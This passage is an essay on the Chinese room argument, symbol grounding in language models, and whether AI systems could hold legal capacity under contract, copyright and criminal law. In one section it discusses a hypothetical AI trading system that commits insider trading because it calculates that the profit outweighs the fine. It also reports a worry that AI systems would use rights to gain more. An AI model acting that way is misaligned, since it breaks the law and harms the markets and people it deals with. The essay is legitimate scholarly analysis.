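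Searle's memorising argument assumes that people have access to everything that goes on inside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several reasons to doubt this. The philosopher Jack Copeland notes that part of the brain may solve equations for catching a cricket ball that the catcher could never solve. David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle or express his beliefs. If running the program did produce a mind that understood Chinese, that mind would not be Searle's, and he would be poorly placed to tell whether it existed.

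This blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to believe that the second mind exists. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes the remaining challenge, which is to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the symbol manipulator at its centre does not. A whole can understand something that its parts do not, since a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. The two sides dispute whether running a program can also produce understanding in this way.

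Supporters of the robot reply concede more. They accept that syntax is not enough, and that a computer shut in a room may not be able to know what a hamburger is. But suppose the computer controlled a body with cameras and arms, and could find, pick up and cook a hamburger. Its symbols would then have causal connections to hamburgers, so supporters deny that the robot has only syntax. The original conclusion still holds for programs by themselves, but it no longer applies to the robot.

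Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he does not know this and sees only more Chinese symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong sort of connection between a machine and the world, which would not show that every sort is wrong. Fodor seems right, because Searle's case shows only that extra input need not give the man understanding, and the causal link between a camera, a hamburger and the robot's internal states could still contribute to what those states are about.

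Other critics give the brain-simulator reply. They imagine a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argue that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program would too. They reject the premise that syntax is not enough, because they think the right formal pattern would be sufficient. They usually rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of.

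Searle then imagines the man in the room operating a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. After the man opens and closes the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the formal structure of the neurons' firing but leaves out the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

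The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument now rests on different support. In the original room, Searle could report that he did not understand. With the pipes, he relies on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this to waving a magnet in a dark room and concluding from the darkness that light does not consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion does not follow, because a hand-held magnet makes such waves far too slowly for anyone to see. Another difficulty arises if surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person would go on talking as before. On Searle's view they might at some point stop meaning anything, yet no one, perhaps not even the patient, could say when. Searle cannot say either, because he never specified which causal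 powers of the brain matter. But his critics have not shown that the formal pattern is what matters, so the result is closer to a stand-off than to a refutation.

The other-minds reply builds on Turing's point that nobody can prove that another person thinks, and holds that machines should be judged by their behaviour, as people are. It challenges the standard of proof rather than any of the three premises. Searle dismisses it in a few lines, saying that his question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This is correct as a point about the nature of understanding, but a court has to decide on evidence. If two parties could behave identically forever while only one understood, the court would have very little evidence to tell them apart. That possibility also raises a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection can favour only what affects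 behaviour, so it could not have selected for genuine understanding if understanding has no such effect.

Elsewhere in the article, Searle gives behaviour more weight. He says that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to it, as long as they knew nothing more about it. They should stop doing so once they learn that a formal program accounts for everything it does. This is the evidential reading applied to machines, and Searle, like Solum, lets knowledge of the mechanism override the evidence of behaviour. But a complete account of a person's neurons would presumably explain that person's behaviour too, and nobody would conclude that the person had no mind.

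Several critics also question how the premise that programs are purely formal applies to a running computer. Unlike a program printed on paper, a running computer is a physical system with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be sufficient for making a cake. Searle would reply that the flour and the oven supply the crumbliness, just as he argues that the brain's physical properties produce understanding. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's original argument is sound.

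### Learning a language from its dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the dispute into a research question by asking how the meanings of symbols could belong to the system that uses them, instead of coming from the people who read its output. Suppose that someone has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because they would go from symbol to symbol forever without learning what any of them meant. He thought a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

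Harnad proposed that some symbols must be tied to perception. In his scheme, a system first forms "iconic" representations, internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto its senses, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns to filter these copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. This produces a "categorical" representation, which can be given the name "horse". Once enough names are grounded in this way, the system can learn the rest from words alone, just as a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. Harnad expected neural networks to be good at learning the features, so he never saw the problem as a barrier to every kind of machine.

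His position is therefore close to the robot reply, and he has since explained why he thinks Searle's answer to it fails. In *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a long exchange with the chatbot GPT-4, he notes that the same computation can run on any suitable hardware, so Searle can run the program himself and report that he still understands no Chinese. Seeing and grasping are not computations of this kind. Searle could carry out a robot's calculations but could not become its camera or hands, so his failure to understand would be no evidence about the whole robot.

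Harnad and his co-workers found that around a thousand words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, provided that the reader already knows what those thousand refer to. People learn these starting words by dealing with the things they refer to. A text-only language model has no starting words, so Harnad thinks it lacks grounding completely. It can still teach its users, much as a dictionary can, because they have the grounding it lacks. Harnad treats feeling as a further problem. He thinks that it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, that a chatbot has no such feeling, and that nobody can explain why a fully capable robot would need it.

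Many models now learn from images as well as text, but this would not by itself satisfy Harnad. He wants a robot that talks and interacts with objects in ways indistinguishable from a person's.

### Whether text can supply meaning

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) present the strongest challenge to Harnad in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A large language model works on vectors, long lists of numbers that stand for words and parts of words, which seem as cut off from the world as Harnad's dictionary symbols. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that researchers have used "grounding" for five different things. It can mean linking a word to the thing it refers to, to a sensory image, to other words, or to a database entry, or linking two speakers' interpretations. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, avoids explaining one representation by another. A sensory image is itself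 a representation, and something still has to make it an image of a horse.

They draw on the leading philosophical theories to find two conditions for an internal state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, learning or selection must have given the state the function of representing the thing, because otherwise the state could not be wrong. For instance, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene when they fire and no edge is there.

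Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can meet both conditions without a body. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so the text carries information about the world to the model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because others have passed the word along. A model that has learned only to predict the next word can be wrong only about the next word. Developers usually then train it further on people's rankings of its answers, with truthfulness as one of the criteria. On this account, that training gives the model the function of matching the facts, so a false answer becomes a mistake about the world.

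That last step is open to doubt. The people who rank the answers reward what looks true to them, so a sceptic could say that the model has acquired the function of satisfying them. Even so, the argument shows that a camera may be neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. It would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would have only recordings made by others.

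They accept Searle's premise that syntax is not enough, but deny that a language model has only syntax. They also say expressly that they are not claiming such models understand anything. On their account, an edge-detecting cell represents edges, but nobody supposes that the cell understands them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. The difference between reference and understanding matters for legal capacity, because if a model's word "flour" refers to flour, the model has met one condition for understanding an order for flour, but perhaps not the others.

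Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether reference matters so much, in reply to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that text alone cannot teach meaning. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make stamps out of clear glass, or sell stamps that exist only online, and people would recognise them as stamps without having seen one before. They know that a stamp is something people buy to get a letter delivered, and what matters is how the idea of a stamp connects with the ideas of payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these connections the word's conceptual role. Text contains many clues to conceptual roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Whether a given model has picked them up depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which nobody can determine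 from its training data or design.

Like the brain-simulator reply, this one challenges the premise that syntax is not enough, because it treats a pattern of relations inside the system as a large part of meaning. It also suits legal vocabulary particularly well. Piantadosi and Hill mention treaties and contracts, and point out that a treaty remains valid after someone burns the paper, so the paper cannot be what the word means. Nobody can point to an indemnity or a breach, and a law student learns such words largely by learning what follows from them. A model might learn them in the same way.

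It works less well for the goods. Someone who knew every connection among "flour", "tonne" and "bread" but could not tell flour from cement would lack something a buyer cares about. Piantadosi and Hill accept that their approach leaves gaps like this and claim only that models capture part of human meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that any number of networks of ideas could be perfectly coherent, and something outside a network has to make it about this world.

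Researchers remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that people should settle the question by studying what is inside the models, not by thought experiments alone. Her approach would suit a court better than Searle's, because an expert witness can testify about how a model works but not about the intuitions that Searle's thought experiment relies on.

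### A ten-year supply contract

Suppose the Chinese room goes into business. It agrees in Chinese to supply a bakery with two tonnes of flour every Monday for ten years, at a price that follows a published index. No person or company stands behind the room as the real seller. The room sends out slips of paper, a mill and a bank act on them, and the flour arrives. When the harvest fails in the sixth year, the room's letters propose a sensible substitute at a discount. Every delivery is on time. If the baker learns how the room works only after the ten years are up, what has she been denied?

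The baker has lost no flour or money, and she has no breach to sue over. A supporter of the competence standard would say that this settles the matter, and that if she feels cheated, it is because she was surprised and not because she was injured.

The man inside cannot have been the supplier, because he did not know that he was selling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rules without knowing what the robot is doing. Searle is not guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent. If the system as a whole understands, as the systems reply holds, it may be the supplier. If it does not, no one on the other side of the contract meant to sell flour.

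The first answer on behalf of the understanding standard is therefore that nobody has undertaken anything. In his earlier *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle argued that one condition of making a promise is that the speaker intends the words to place him under an obligation. The room produces the words but, if he is right about the room, has no such intention. For ten years the baker could count on the deliveries, but the room did not owe them to her. Had she told it in a bad month that it could skip one, she would have changed its output without releasing anyone from a duty.

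Some philosophers support this view because they think commitment is part of meaning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) cites Robert Brandom's view that accountability and commitment help to constitute meaning, and adds that they require genuine agency. It argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by working on material that humans have already made meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland thought that genuine intelligence presupposes a capacity for "commitment in how one lives". If either view is right, a system that cannot commit itself has not quite said "we agree to supply", even if those words appear in the contract.

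Brandom's account does not fully support this answer, though. He describes commitments as statuses that speakers track in one another, rather like a score in a game, and a community might decide to keep score for the room. A court could do so by declaring that the room owed the flour and ordering payment from its bank account if the flour did not come. The baker would then have had a debtor in every sense that affected her business, even if no one had ever felt bound. So the answer is persuasive about promising between people but less persuasive about legal obligation, which the law often imposes regardless of whether anyone meant to take it on.

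The other answer is that nobody grasps why the obligation binds. Someone who does can handle situations that the contract's wording doesn't cover. For example, a load of flour might meet every term of the written specification but smell of diesel. A supplier who knows what flour is for will not send it, and one who understands a promise will accept the cost of replacing it without waiting for a court order. Ten good years are evidence about the situations that came up in those years, which may not have included one like this.

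However, Searle stipulated that the room's answers always match those of a native speaker. An honest native speaker would hold back the flour, so the room will too. If the room's lack of understanding eventually showed in what it did, a demanding test of competence could detect it. If it never showed, the baker would have lost nothing she could ever have noticed.

The understanding standard has a practical advantage because courts ask whether a party had capacity on the day it signed, when the ten-year record does not yet exist. A buyer who knows that her supplier understands what is at stake has reason to trust it beyond the cases anyone has tested. But this makes understanding valuable as a sign of how the supplier will behave, and extensive testing or a large deposit might give her the same assurance. Defenders who insist on understanding for its own sake have to return to the claim that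 without an undertaking there was never an agreement, even after ten years of deliveries.

### The missing legal premise

Searle's article concerns minds and programs and does not discuss legal capacity. To reach a legal conclusion from it, someone would have to argue along these lines:

1. Running a program does not by itself produce semantics.
2. This AI system has nothing relevant beyond the running of a program.
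3. Legal capacity requires semantics.
4. Therefore this AI system lacks legal capacity.

Searle argued only for the claim about programs. The robot reply and the vector grounding argument apply to the separate claim that a particular system has nothing more than a program. A model that controls machinery, or that has inherited connections to the world through human writing, may have something that the man in the room lacks.

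The claim that legal capacity requires semantics is a claim about law, and Searle's Chinese room thought experiment cannot establish it. Solum could have accepted Searle's whole argument and still supported appointing the program as trustee. Someone could also reject Searle's argument and keep the legal claim. For example, a person who thinks that a capable language model grasps what a contract is could apply the understanding standard strictly and conclude that the model meets it.

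The legal claim has defenders, although most of them were writing about people. Naffine's rationalists are committed to it, since their legal person is someone who can understand a rule and act on it. In contract law, it is part of the tradition that bases obligation on the will of the parties. The best-known modern version is Charles Fried's *Contract as Promise* (1981), which argues that contracts bind because people can deliberately take on new obligations. It is hard to see how anyone could do this deliberately without knowing what an obligation is. The rule that an agent must understand the nature of the act, which Chopra and White wanted to adapt for software, is a weaker form of the same requirement.

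How much understanding these defenders would require is a separate question. Searle admitted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well and German even less. His argument did not need a threshold, because he took the room to understand no Chinese at all, but a legal rule would need one. Many adults sign mortgages whose terms they understand poorly, and the law still holds them to those terms.

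## The case that the answer depends on what the legal rule is for

Solum gave one answer for trustees and another for constitutional rights, and a third group of writers generalizes this approach. They think one should ask what a particular rule is for, and then which features of a mind are necessary for the rule to serve that purpose. In their view, it is a mistake to ask whether legal capacity in general requires competence or understanding. The same AI system might then qualify under one rule and fail under another.

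### The will to make a copy

The most detailed example comes from copyright law. *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (Chatterjee and Fromer, 2019) examines the American rule that only a "volitional act" of copying makes someone directly liable, meaning the person must have willed that particular copy. This requirement is minimal, because infringement otherwise needs no guilty mind and people can infringe without knowing they are copying.

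The rule developed in the 1990s, when the Church of Scientology sued a former minister who had posted church texts online, together with internet companies whose servers had copied the posts. The court would not treat the companies as direct infringers, because their systems had made the copies without human intervention. In 2008 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly about a cable company whose equipment recorded television programmes at customers' request. It held that the customer had made the copy, because the equipment carried out the customer's command automatically. If the customer had asked an employee to work the recorder, the employee would have acted volitionally.

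Chatterjee and Fromer test this contrast by imagining an internet in which a human clerk replaces each server, copying whatever arrives and passing it on. Under the courts' reasoning, every step in that network would involve volition, while no step in the real internet would, even though both networks would do exactly the same thing.

They use a distinction from David Chalmers to explain what has gone wrong. A mental state can have conscious properties, which are how it feels, and functional properties, which are what it does. Pain, for example, feels unpleasant, but it also has a functional role, since damage to the body usually causes it and it makes people cry out and pull away. In humans the two kinds of property normally occur together, so the law has rarely had to specify which kind its mental requirements refer to.

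Chatterjee and Fromer argue that copyright's rule may need only the functional kind. On the dominant American theory, copyright gives authors an incentive to create by making it costly for others to copy them. For this to work, a potential copier has to respond to the cost, and it is not clear why the copier would also need experiences. They add that courts have held people liable for copying subconsciously, including the singer Michael Bolton, over a song by the Isley Brothers. If liability doesn't depend on whether Bolton knew he was copying, it seems unlikely to depend on whether copying felt like anything. This second argument is weaker, because Bolton was awake and wrote a song on purpose. His case shows only that a person can be liable without knowing one particular fact. Chatterjee and Fromer concede that "subconscious" does not mean lacking all experience.

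A machine with functional volition would have to pause before copying, assess whether the material is likely to be protected, and be able to decline on that basis. A program that fetches songs for its users could do this, but an ordinary photocopier cannot, because pressing the button leaves it no alternative. Chatterjee and Fromer also consider a higher bar, requiring the machine to judge whether the copying was fair use, the defence that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. In 2019 they thought such a machine was far off. A current language model can write a reasoned fair-use analysis, but how often it gets the answer right is an open question.

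Oddly, under Chatterjee and Fromer's reading, a company could avoid direct liability by building a machine that never looks at what it copies. They expect that providers might try to design around the rule, but reply that this bears on whether the rule is good, not on what it currently requires.

Their conclusion is also narrower than a claim about legal capacity. A machine with functional volition would count as its provider's agent, and the provider would be liable for the copies it makes, just as it would be for copies made by an employee. The machine would not be liable, because it has no money and no legal status. Only their method carries over to legal capacity.

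### Consciousness, function and aboutness

Chatterjee and Fromer move from copyright to a tentative general rule. Consciousness may matter where the law treats an actor as a holder of rights, as when it recognises an author, or as a responsible agent, as when it punishes a criminal. Function may be all that matters where the law only protects other people from the actor. They call this a preliminary hypothesis and leave its defence to later work. They also give a reason to doubt it by imagining a machine that deliberates about right and wrong and acts on its conclusions as a person would, but feels nothing. They wonder why the missing feeling should matter to its moral agency.

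Chatterjee and Fromer acknowledge a larger gap in a footnote, where they set aside intentionality, or aboutness, partly for simplicity and partly because they think the contrast between consciousness and function is probably more important to the law. They present Searle's Chinese room argument as one about conscious mental states, but it is about intentionality, since the man in the room is fully conscious and still has no idea what the Chinese symbols mean.

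Their method extends fairly easily to intentionality. For any rule, one can ask whether it would fail in its purpose if the actor's internal states were not about anything. The copyright example suggests an answer. A machine that decides by file name will copy a protected song once someone renames the file, so it has not really assessed the song. To do what Chatterjee and Fromer ask, the machine needs internal states that track the song itself and guide its decision. One could call this functional intentionality, which the subtitle of *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) presents as something to measure in AI systems. An expert witness could test for it by renaming the file or playing the song in a different key.

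Searle would say that this is not real understanding, because the machine's states are about songs only as interpreted by the people who build and use it. This makes no difference to the copyright holder, since the refusal to copy protects the song either way. A rule needs to require real understanding only if its purpose depends on what the words or acts mean to the actor. Asking what a rule is for therefore doesn't settle the dispute over the Chinese room, but it shows which rules depend on the outcome.

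### Protecting the parties to a transaction

Capacity rules serve at least four purposes. They protect people who cannot look after their own interests, protect those who deal with such people, help settle who deserves blame, and determine who may hold and exercise rights.

When a ten-year-old sells a bicycle for the price of an ice cream, the law lets the child undo the sale because the child could not understand what they were giving up. A child may recite the terms perfectly and still not grasp that the bicycle is gone for good, so good performance is a poor guide here. A rule meant to protect people from bargains they cannot understand therefore calls for the understanding standard, though at a modest level. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, quoted in the forum post *Formalizing rights and duties for legal personhood*, calls the demand for a full understanding of a transaction's legal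 consequences "far too strong". Adults of sound mind very often lack that understanding.

The rule makes sense for an AI system only if a bad bargain could harm the system itself. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, uses "ultimate value" to mean mattering in one's own right, as children and animals do. If an AI system has no ultimate value, there is no vulnerable party to protect, and neither standard serves a purpose. Someone might still trick a hospital's purchasing program into paying ten times the proper price, but the loss would fall on the hospital, which needs a program competent enough to resist such tricks. If AI systems ever came to have ultimate value, they would need the same protection as children, and the understanding standard would apply to them too.

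The other party to a contract has different worries. A supplier wants to know that the buyer will do what it has agreed to do, and competence is enough for that. Kurki argues that contracting with an AI system makes sense if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it has signed. Felt understanding might be necessary for a moral contract, he writes, but "certainly not for legal contracts". Elsewhere, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), he says that operating with contracts requires "some understanding of the legal-normative world". The two statements are consistent if understanding can be functional, meaning that the system registers that signing changes what it must do and acts on that, whether or not it feels anything. This puts Kurki somewhere between the two standards, since he would not accept even a long record of punctual deliveries as sufficient if the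 system could not distinguish a promise from a forecast.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) reaches a similar result with the example of an executor of a will. Someone leaves behind an AI system to represent them after death, with instructions to divide an estate among relatives and run a charitable foundation "in the spirit of my values". According to the paper, the system's fitness depends on whether it is faithful to those values, consistent, hard to manipulate and basically competent with assets, none of which involves consciously forming an intention. The example is a good argument against requiring consciousness but a weaker one against requiring understanding, because following the spirit of an instruction takes some grasp of what it is about. However, the relatives would care about that grasp only so far as it affected the system's decisions.

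As Chopra and White pointed out, the other party also needs someone who can pay, so a capacity rule with this purpose would have to require assets or insurance as well.

### Blame and rights

Kurki imagines an AI system that trades shares on its own account and commits insider trading because it calculates that the likely profit exceeds the likely fine. A larger fine would have changed the calculation. So would the threat of disabling the system, even if it had no fear of being disabled, because a disabled system cannot reach its goals. If punishment is meant to deter, an offender only needs to respond to penalties in the right way, and the competence standard follows.

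The result changes if the purpose of punishment is to give wrongdoers what they deserve. Blaming someone means saying that they should have known better, which is hard to say to something for which the act had no meaning. Blame in this sense requires understanding, and so, roughly, does the criminal law requirement of intent or knowledge. Kurki allows that AI systems might not be suitable targets for this kind of punishment.

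Chatterjee and Fromer's tentative rule needs an amendment because consciousness alone does not make anyone blameworthy. A two-year-old who pushes a baby off a sofa is conscious, but does not grasp what the push will do or why it is wrong. Blame may require both consciousness and a grasp of such things, but that claim needs a separate argument, which they do not offer. Compensation, by contrast, makes up for the victim's loss, so it belongs with the rules that protect other people and does not depend on whether anyone deserves blame.

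Strictly speaking, holding rights depends on personhood, while capacity concerns exercising them, for example by suing for a debt or waiving it. The law gives some rights for the holder's own sake. Infants have these rights without competence or understanding, so neither can be a condition of having them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, report that legal and philosophical accounts of natural personhood usually cite sentience and the capacity for self-governance. They judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria. The conscious properties that Chatterjee and Fromer emphasise are most plausibly relevant to the question of who holds these rights.

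Other rights serve a practical purpose. In one of Kurki's examples, a property tycoon is so unpopular that nobody in a district will deal with him. He sets up a company to promote business there and puts an AI system in permanent control of it, using the company-law method that Bayern described. A woman then owes the company $5,000. The debt has to be owed to somebody, and it cannot be the tycoon, because he has given up the company. Kurki concludes that the AI system can hold the right as the company's administrator, even if it does not matter for its own sake. For such rights, the sensible requirement is competence at administration. Kurki would still class the system as a legal person if it began to run the company to everyone's detriment, though he thinks the law would then probably be making a moral error.

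### Legal status as a tool

Some writers think the search for the right mental property is unnecessary. They see legal status as a device that lawmakers create and should judge by its effects.

Kurki uses the term "Orthodox View" for the familiar definition of a legal person as a holder of legal rights or duties. He calls this definition formal because it specifies so little about the holder's legal position. It runs into difficulty with a Virginia statute that gives small delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Read literally, the statute would make the robots legal persons under the formal definition. Kurki thinks the wording may only be shorthand for applying the rules about pedestrians, and notes that the state's code also speaks of the rights of a bicycle. A driver who crushed one of the robots would presumably have to compensate its owner.

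Kurki's own account, the Bundle Theory, is substantive. He holds that legal personhood consists of many separable elements, which he calls incidents. An infant can hold the passive incidents, such as owning property and having the law's protection against violence. The active incidents, which together make up legal capacity, require some agency. A legislature could give an AI system a few incidents and withhold the rest, so Kurki's theory suits the purpose-based view better than the formal account does. He does not argue that AI systems should have any incidents.

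The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant hold the purest version of the tool view. Kurki reports that they describe legal personhood as a fiction and seem to assume that the law can give it to almost anything. They still oppose giving it to AI systems, mainly because people could use artificial persons to escape liability.

The International Tin Council shows how this can happen without machines. The Council, an organisation of states, took on large debts while trying to control the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985 and the Council could not pay. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the Council, which had its own legal personality. The Council's officials presumably understood what a debt was, but this did not help the creditors.

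Anyone who judges legal status by its effects must still consider competence, since a trustee program that invests badly has bad effects. The tool view and the purpose-based view therefore often lead to the same recommendation. They differ on rights that exist for the holder's own sake. If legal personhood were only a useful device, the objection to denying it to slaves would be that the policy worked badly. Defenders of the tool view can avoid this conclusion by counting respect for moral rights among the law's purposes, but then they have to say who has moral rights, which again raises the question about minds.

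### Consciousness as a requirement

In *The Rights Monster*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2026) take the much stricter position that natural personhood requires consciousness that is unified, lasts over time, and includes experiences that are strongly good or bad for the subject. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. Even if one were, they argue, its consciousness would be the wrong kind, and the swarm-like nature of the latest systems makes this worse. On their view, no level of competence or purely functional grasp of the law could make up for the lack of the right kind of consciousness.

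They assess company-style personhood separately, by its consequences, and oppose that too. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, warns that such an agent would inherit the rights companies have gained over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that some AI systems would use any rights they had to obtain more. Alexander and Simon are less worried about corporate status, because a state can dissolve the corporations it creates. But that power might become harder to use once the company was funding the campaigns of the people who hold it.

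Hoel and Aguirre thus use one test for natural personhood and another for corporate personhood, which brings them closer to the purpose-based view than their conclusions suggest. Their consciousness requirement also concerns personhood and has little bearing on capacity.

A rule that depended on consciousness would be hard to apply in court. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, expect tests of AI systems to become more sophisticated, but argue that no empirical test can show, without further interpretation, that it has measured consciousness. This is a problem for Hoel and Aguirre and for the half of Chatterjee and Fromer's rule that relies on consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre recommend building "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. That might reduce the doubt, but a court would still have to accept somebody's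 theory of consciousness on trust.

### Whether anyone could predict the result

A supplier negotiating with an AI system needs to know on the day of signing whether the contract will bind. If capacity depends on what each rule is for, the supplier may have to wait until a court decides the rule's purpose. Many rules also have more than one purpose. The rule that lets a child undo a sale protects the child, but it harms an honest buyer. If one of a rule's purposes requires understanding and another requires competence, someone has to rank them. Chatterjee and Fromer offer no ranking, and they admit that going through the law one requirement at a time would be laborious.

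Defenders can reply that capacity already varies between transactions and between fields of law. A German ten-year-old who cannot buy a bicycle alone may still have to pay for a broken window. Kurki notes that a Finnish court can convict a defendant who is of unsound mind at trial but was of sound mind at the time of the crime. Before the Civil War, enslaved Americans could not make enforceable contracts, but courts could convict them of crimes, and they could appeal. This last example shows that the law can operate with divided status, and also how badly things can go when the people who choose the purposes don't have to live with the results.

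The reply is sound but incomplete. For human beings, the variation rests on a default presumption that adults have capacity, so a shopkeeper rarely has to think about it. AI systems would enter the market without that presumption. A legislature could supply one by listing the kinds of transaction that a registered system may enter and the funds that must back it. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend registration, though their aim is to stop people from using AI systems to avoid liability. Kurki's scheme also allows for supervision. A system could have its own funds while a human being kept the power to cancel its contracts, much as a parent can supervise a teenager's spending. The supplier could then check the register before signing to see what the system may do alone and who can cancel the deal.

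## Whether contract law's objective test does without minds

A supplier dealing with human buyers already gets much of the certainty it wants from the objective theory of contract. Under this theory, courts decide whether two parties have a contract by how a reasonable person would understand what they said and did, not by what they privately meant. *Agentic...Zombies?*, a blog post by the contracts scholar Hoffman, quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a contract depends on the agreement of "two sets of external signs". In 1911 another American judge, Learned Hand, wrote that courts would hold a man to the usual meaning of his words even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else.

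On this evidence, contract law looks like the best legal support for the constitutive reading, on which only conduct matters. If signs are enough, a machine that produces the right ones should be able to make a contract. But the cases behind the theory are less simple than its slogans.

### Oats and a farm

The standard English authority is *Smith v Hughes* (1871). A farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of oats, and the trainer agreed to buy. The oats were new, and the trainer refused to complete the purchase, saying the deal had been for old ones. The farmer sued. Mr Justice Blackburn said that a man who behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is agreeing to the other side's terms is as bound as if he had meant to agree, provided the other side makes the contract "upon that belief".

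The court ordered a new trial because the jury might have misunderstood the judge's directions. The Singapore Court of Appeal explains the relevant distinction in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It did not help the trainer if the farmer merely knew that the trainer thought the oats were old, because a seller may keep quiet while a buyer makes a bad guess about the goods. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats. The jury therefore had to decide what the farmer believed about the trainer's beliefs, even though the case is famous for a test that excludes private thoughts.

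The favourite American case is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), from the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. On the evening of 20 December 1952, W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking together. Zehmer had refused several earlier offers from Lucy to buy his farm of about 470 acres. According to Quimbee's *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a case brief for students, Lucy now offered $50,000 and they discussed it for forty minutes, with Zehmer doubting that Lucy could raise the money. Zehmer then wrote out an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that it had been a joke, and that he had told his wife so in a whisper before she signed.

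The court made the Zehmers sell. Lucy had not heard the whisper, and he had seen a long discussion of price followed by a signed document. A reasonable person in his place would have thought he had bought a farm. If a secret joke could cancel a sale, any seller who regretted the sale could claim to have been joking, and the buyer would have no way to prove otherwise.

That last reason fits the evidential reading as well as the constitutive one. A court might ignore Zehmer's account of his thoughts because his thoughts are irrelevant, or because an account he gave after the event, with a farm at stake, was worthless as evidence of them.

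### What the listener believed

Lucy would have lost if he had heard the whisper. As Hoffman points out, the test in the case has two parts: a reasonable person must take the words as making a contract, and the person trying to enforce them must actually have taken them that way. Hoffman teaches the case as open to criticism on the second part. Lucy brought liquor and a witness, hurried to formalise the deal the next day, and offered $5 to seal it, which might suggest that he suspected the seller was not serious. Hoffman admits that each of these facts could also suggest the opposite, but they are relevant only because Lucy's own belief matters.

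Solan (2007), in *Contract as Agreement*, built a general account on this neglected half of the test. He noticed that nearly all the textbook cases have the same pattern. In a typical one, from Missouri in 1907, Embry ran a dry goods company's sample department on one-year contracts and threatened to quit in the busy Christmas season unless the company renewed his contract. His superior answered, "Go ahead, you're all right", and later testified that he had never meant this as a commitment. The appeal court held that if a reasonable person would take the words as a promise, the superior's private intention could not prevent a contract. The speaker's intention looks irrelevant in such cases, but not in the others Solan adds, where the listener knew what the speaker really meant or both sides meant something that an outsider would have missed.

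| Would a reasonable person hear a promise? | Did the speaker mean one? | Did the listener believe there was one? | Does the promise bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The slogans of Holmes and Hand describe the second row. In the third row, the outward signs of agreement are perfect, but there is no contract because neither side thought there was one. In the last row there is a contract even though the signs are poor.

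Solan offers two explanations for the second row, and each depends on somebody's mind. The first is that ordinary meaning is a good proxy for the speaker's intention, since people mostly mean what their words usually mean. The second, which he calls "formation estoppel," protects the listener's understanding. If a reasonable person would take the speaker's words as a promise, and the listener did, the speaker may not later deny having meant one. Solan concludes that if the speaker never meant to promise, and admits it before the listener has done much in reliance, making the speaker pay the full value of the lost bargain may be too generous to the listener.

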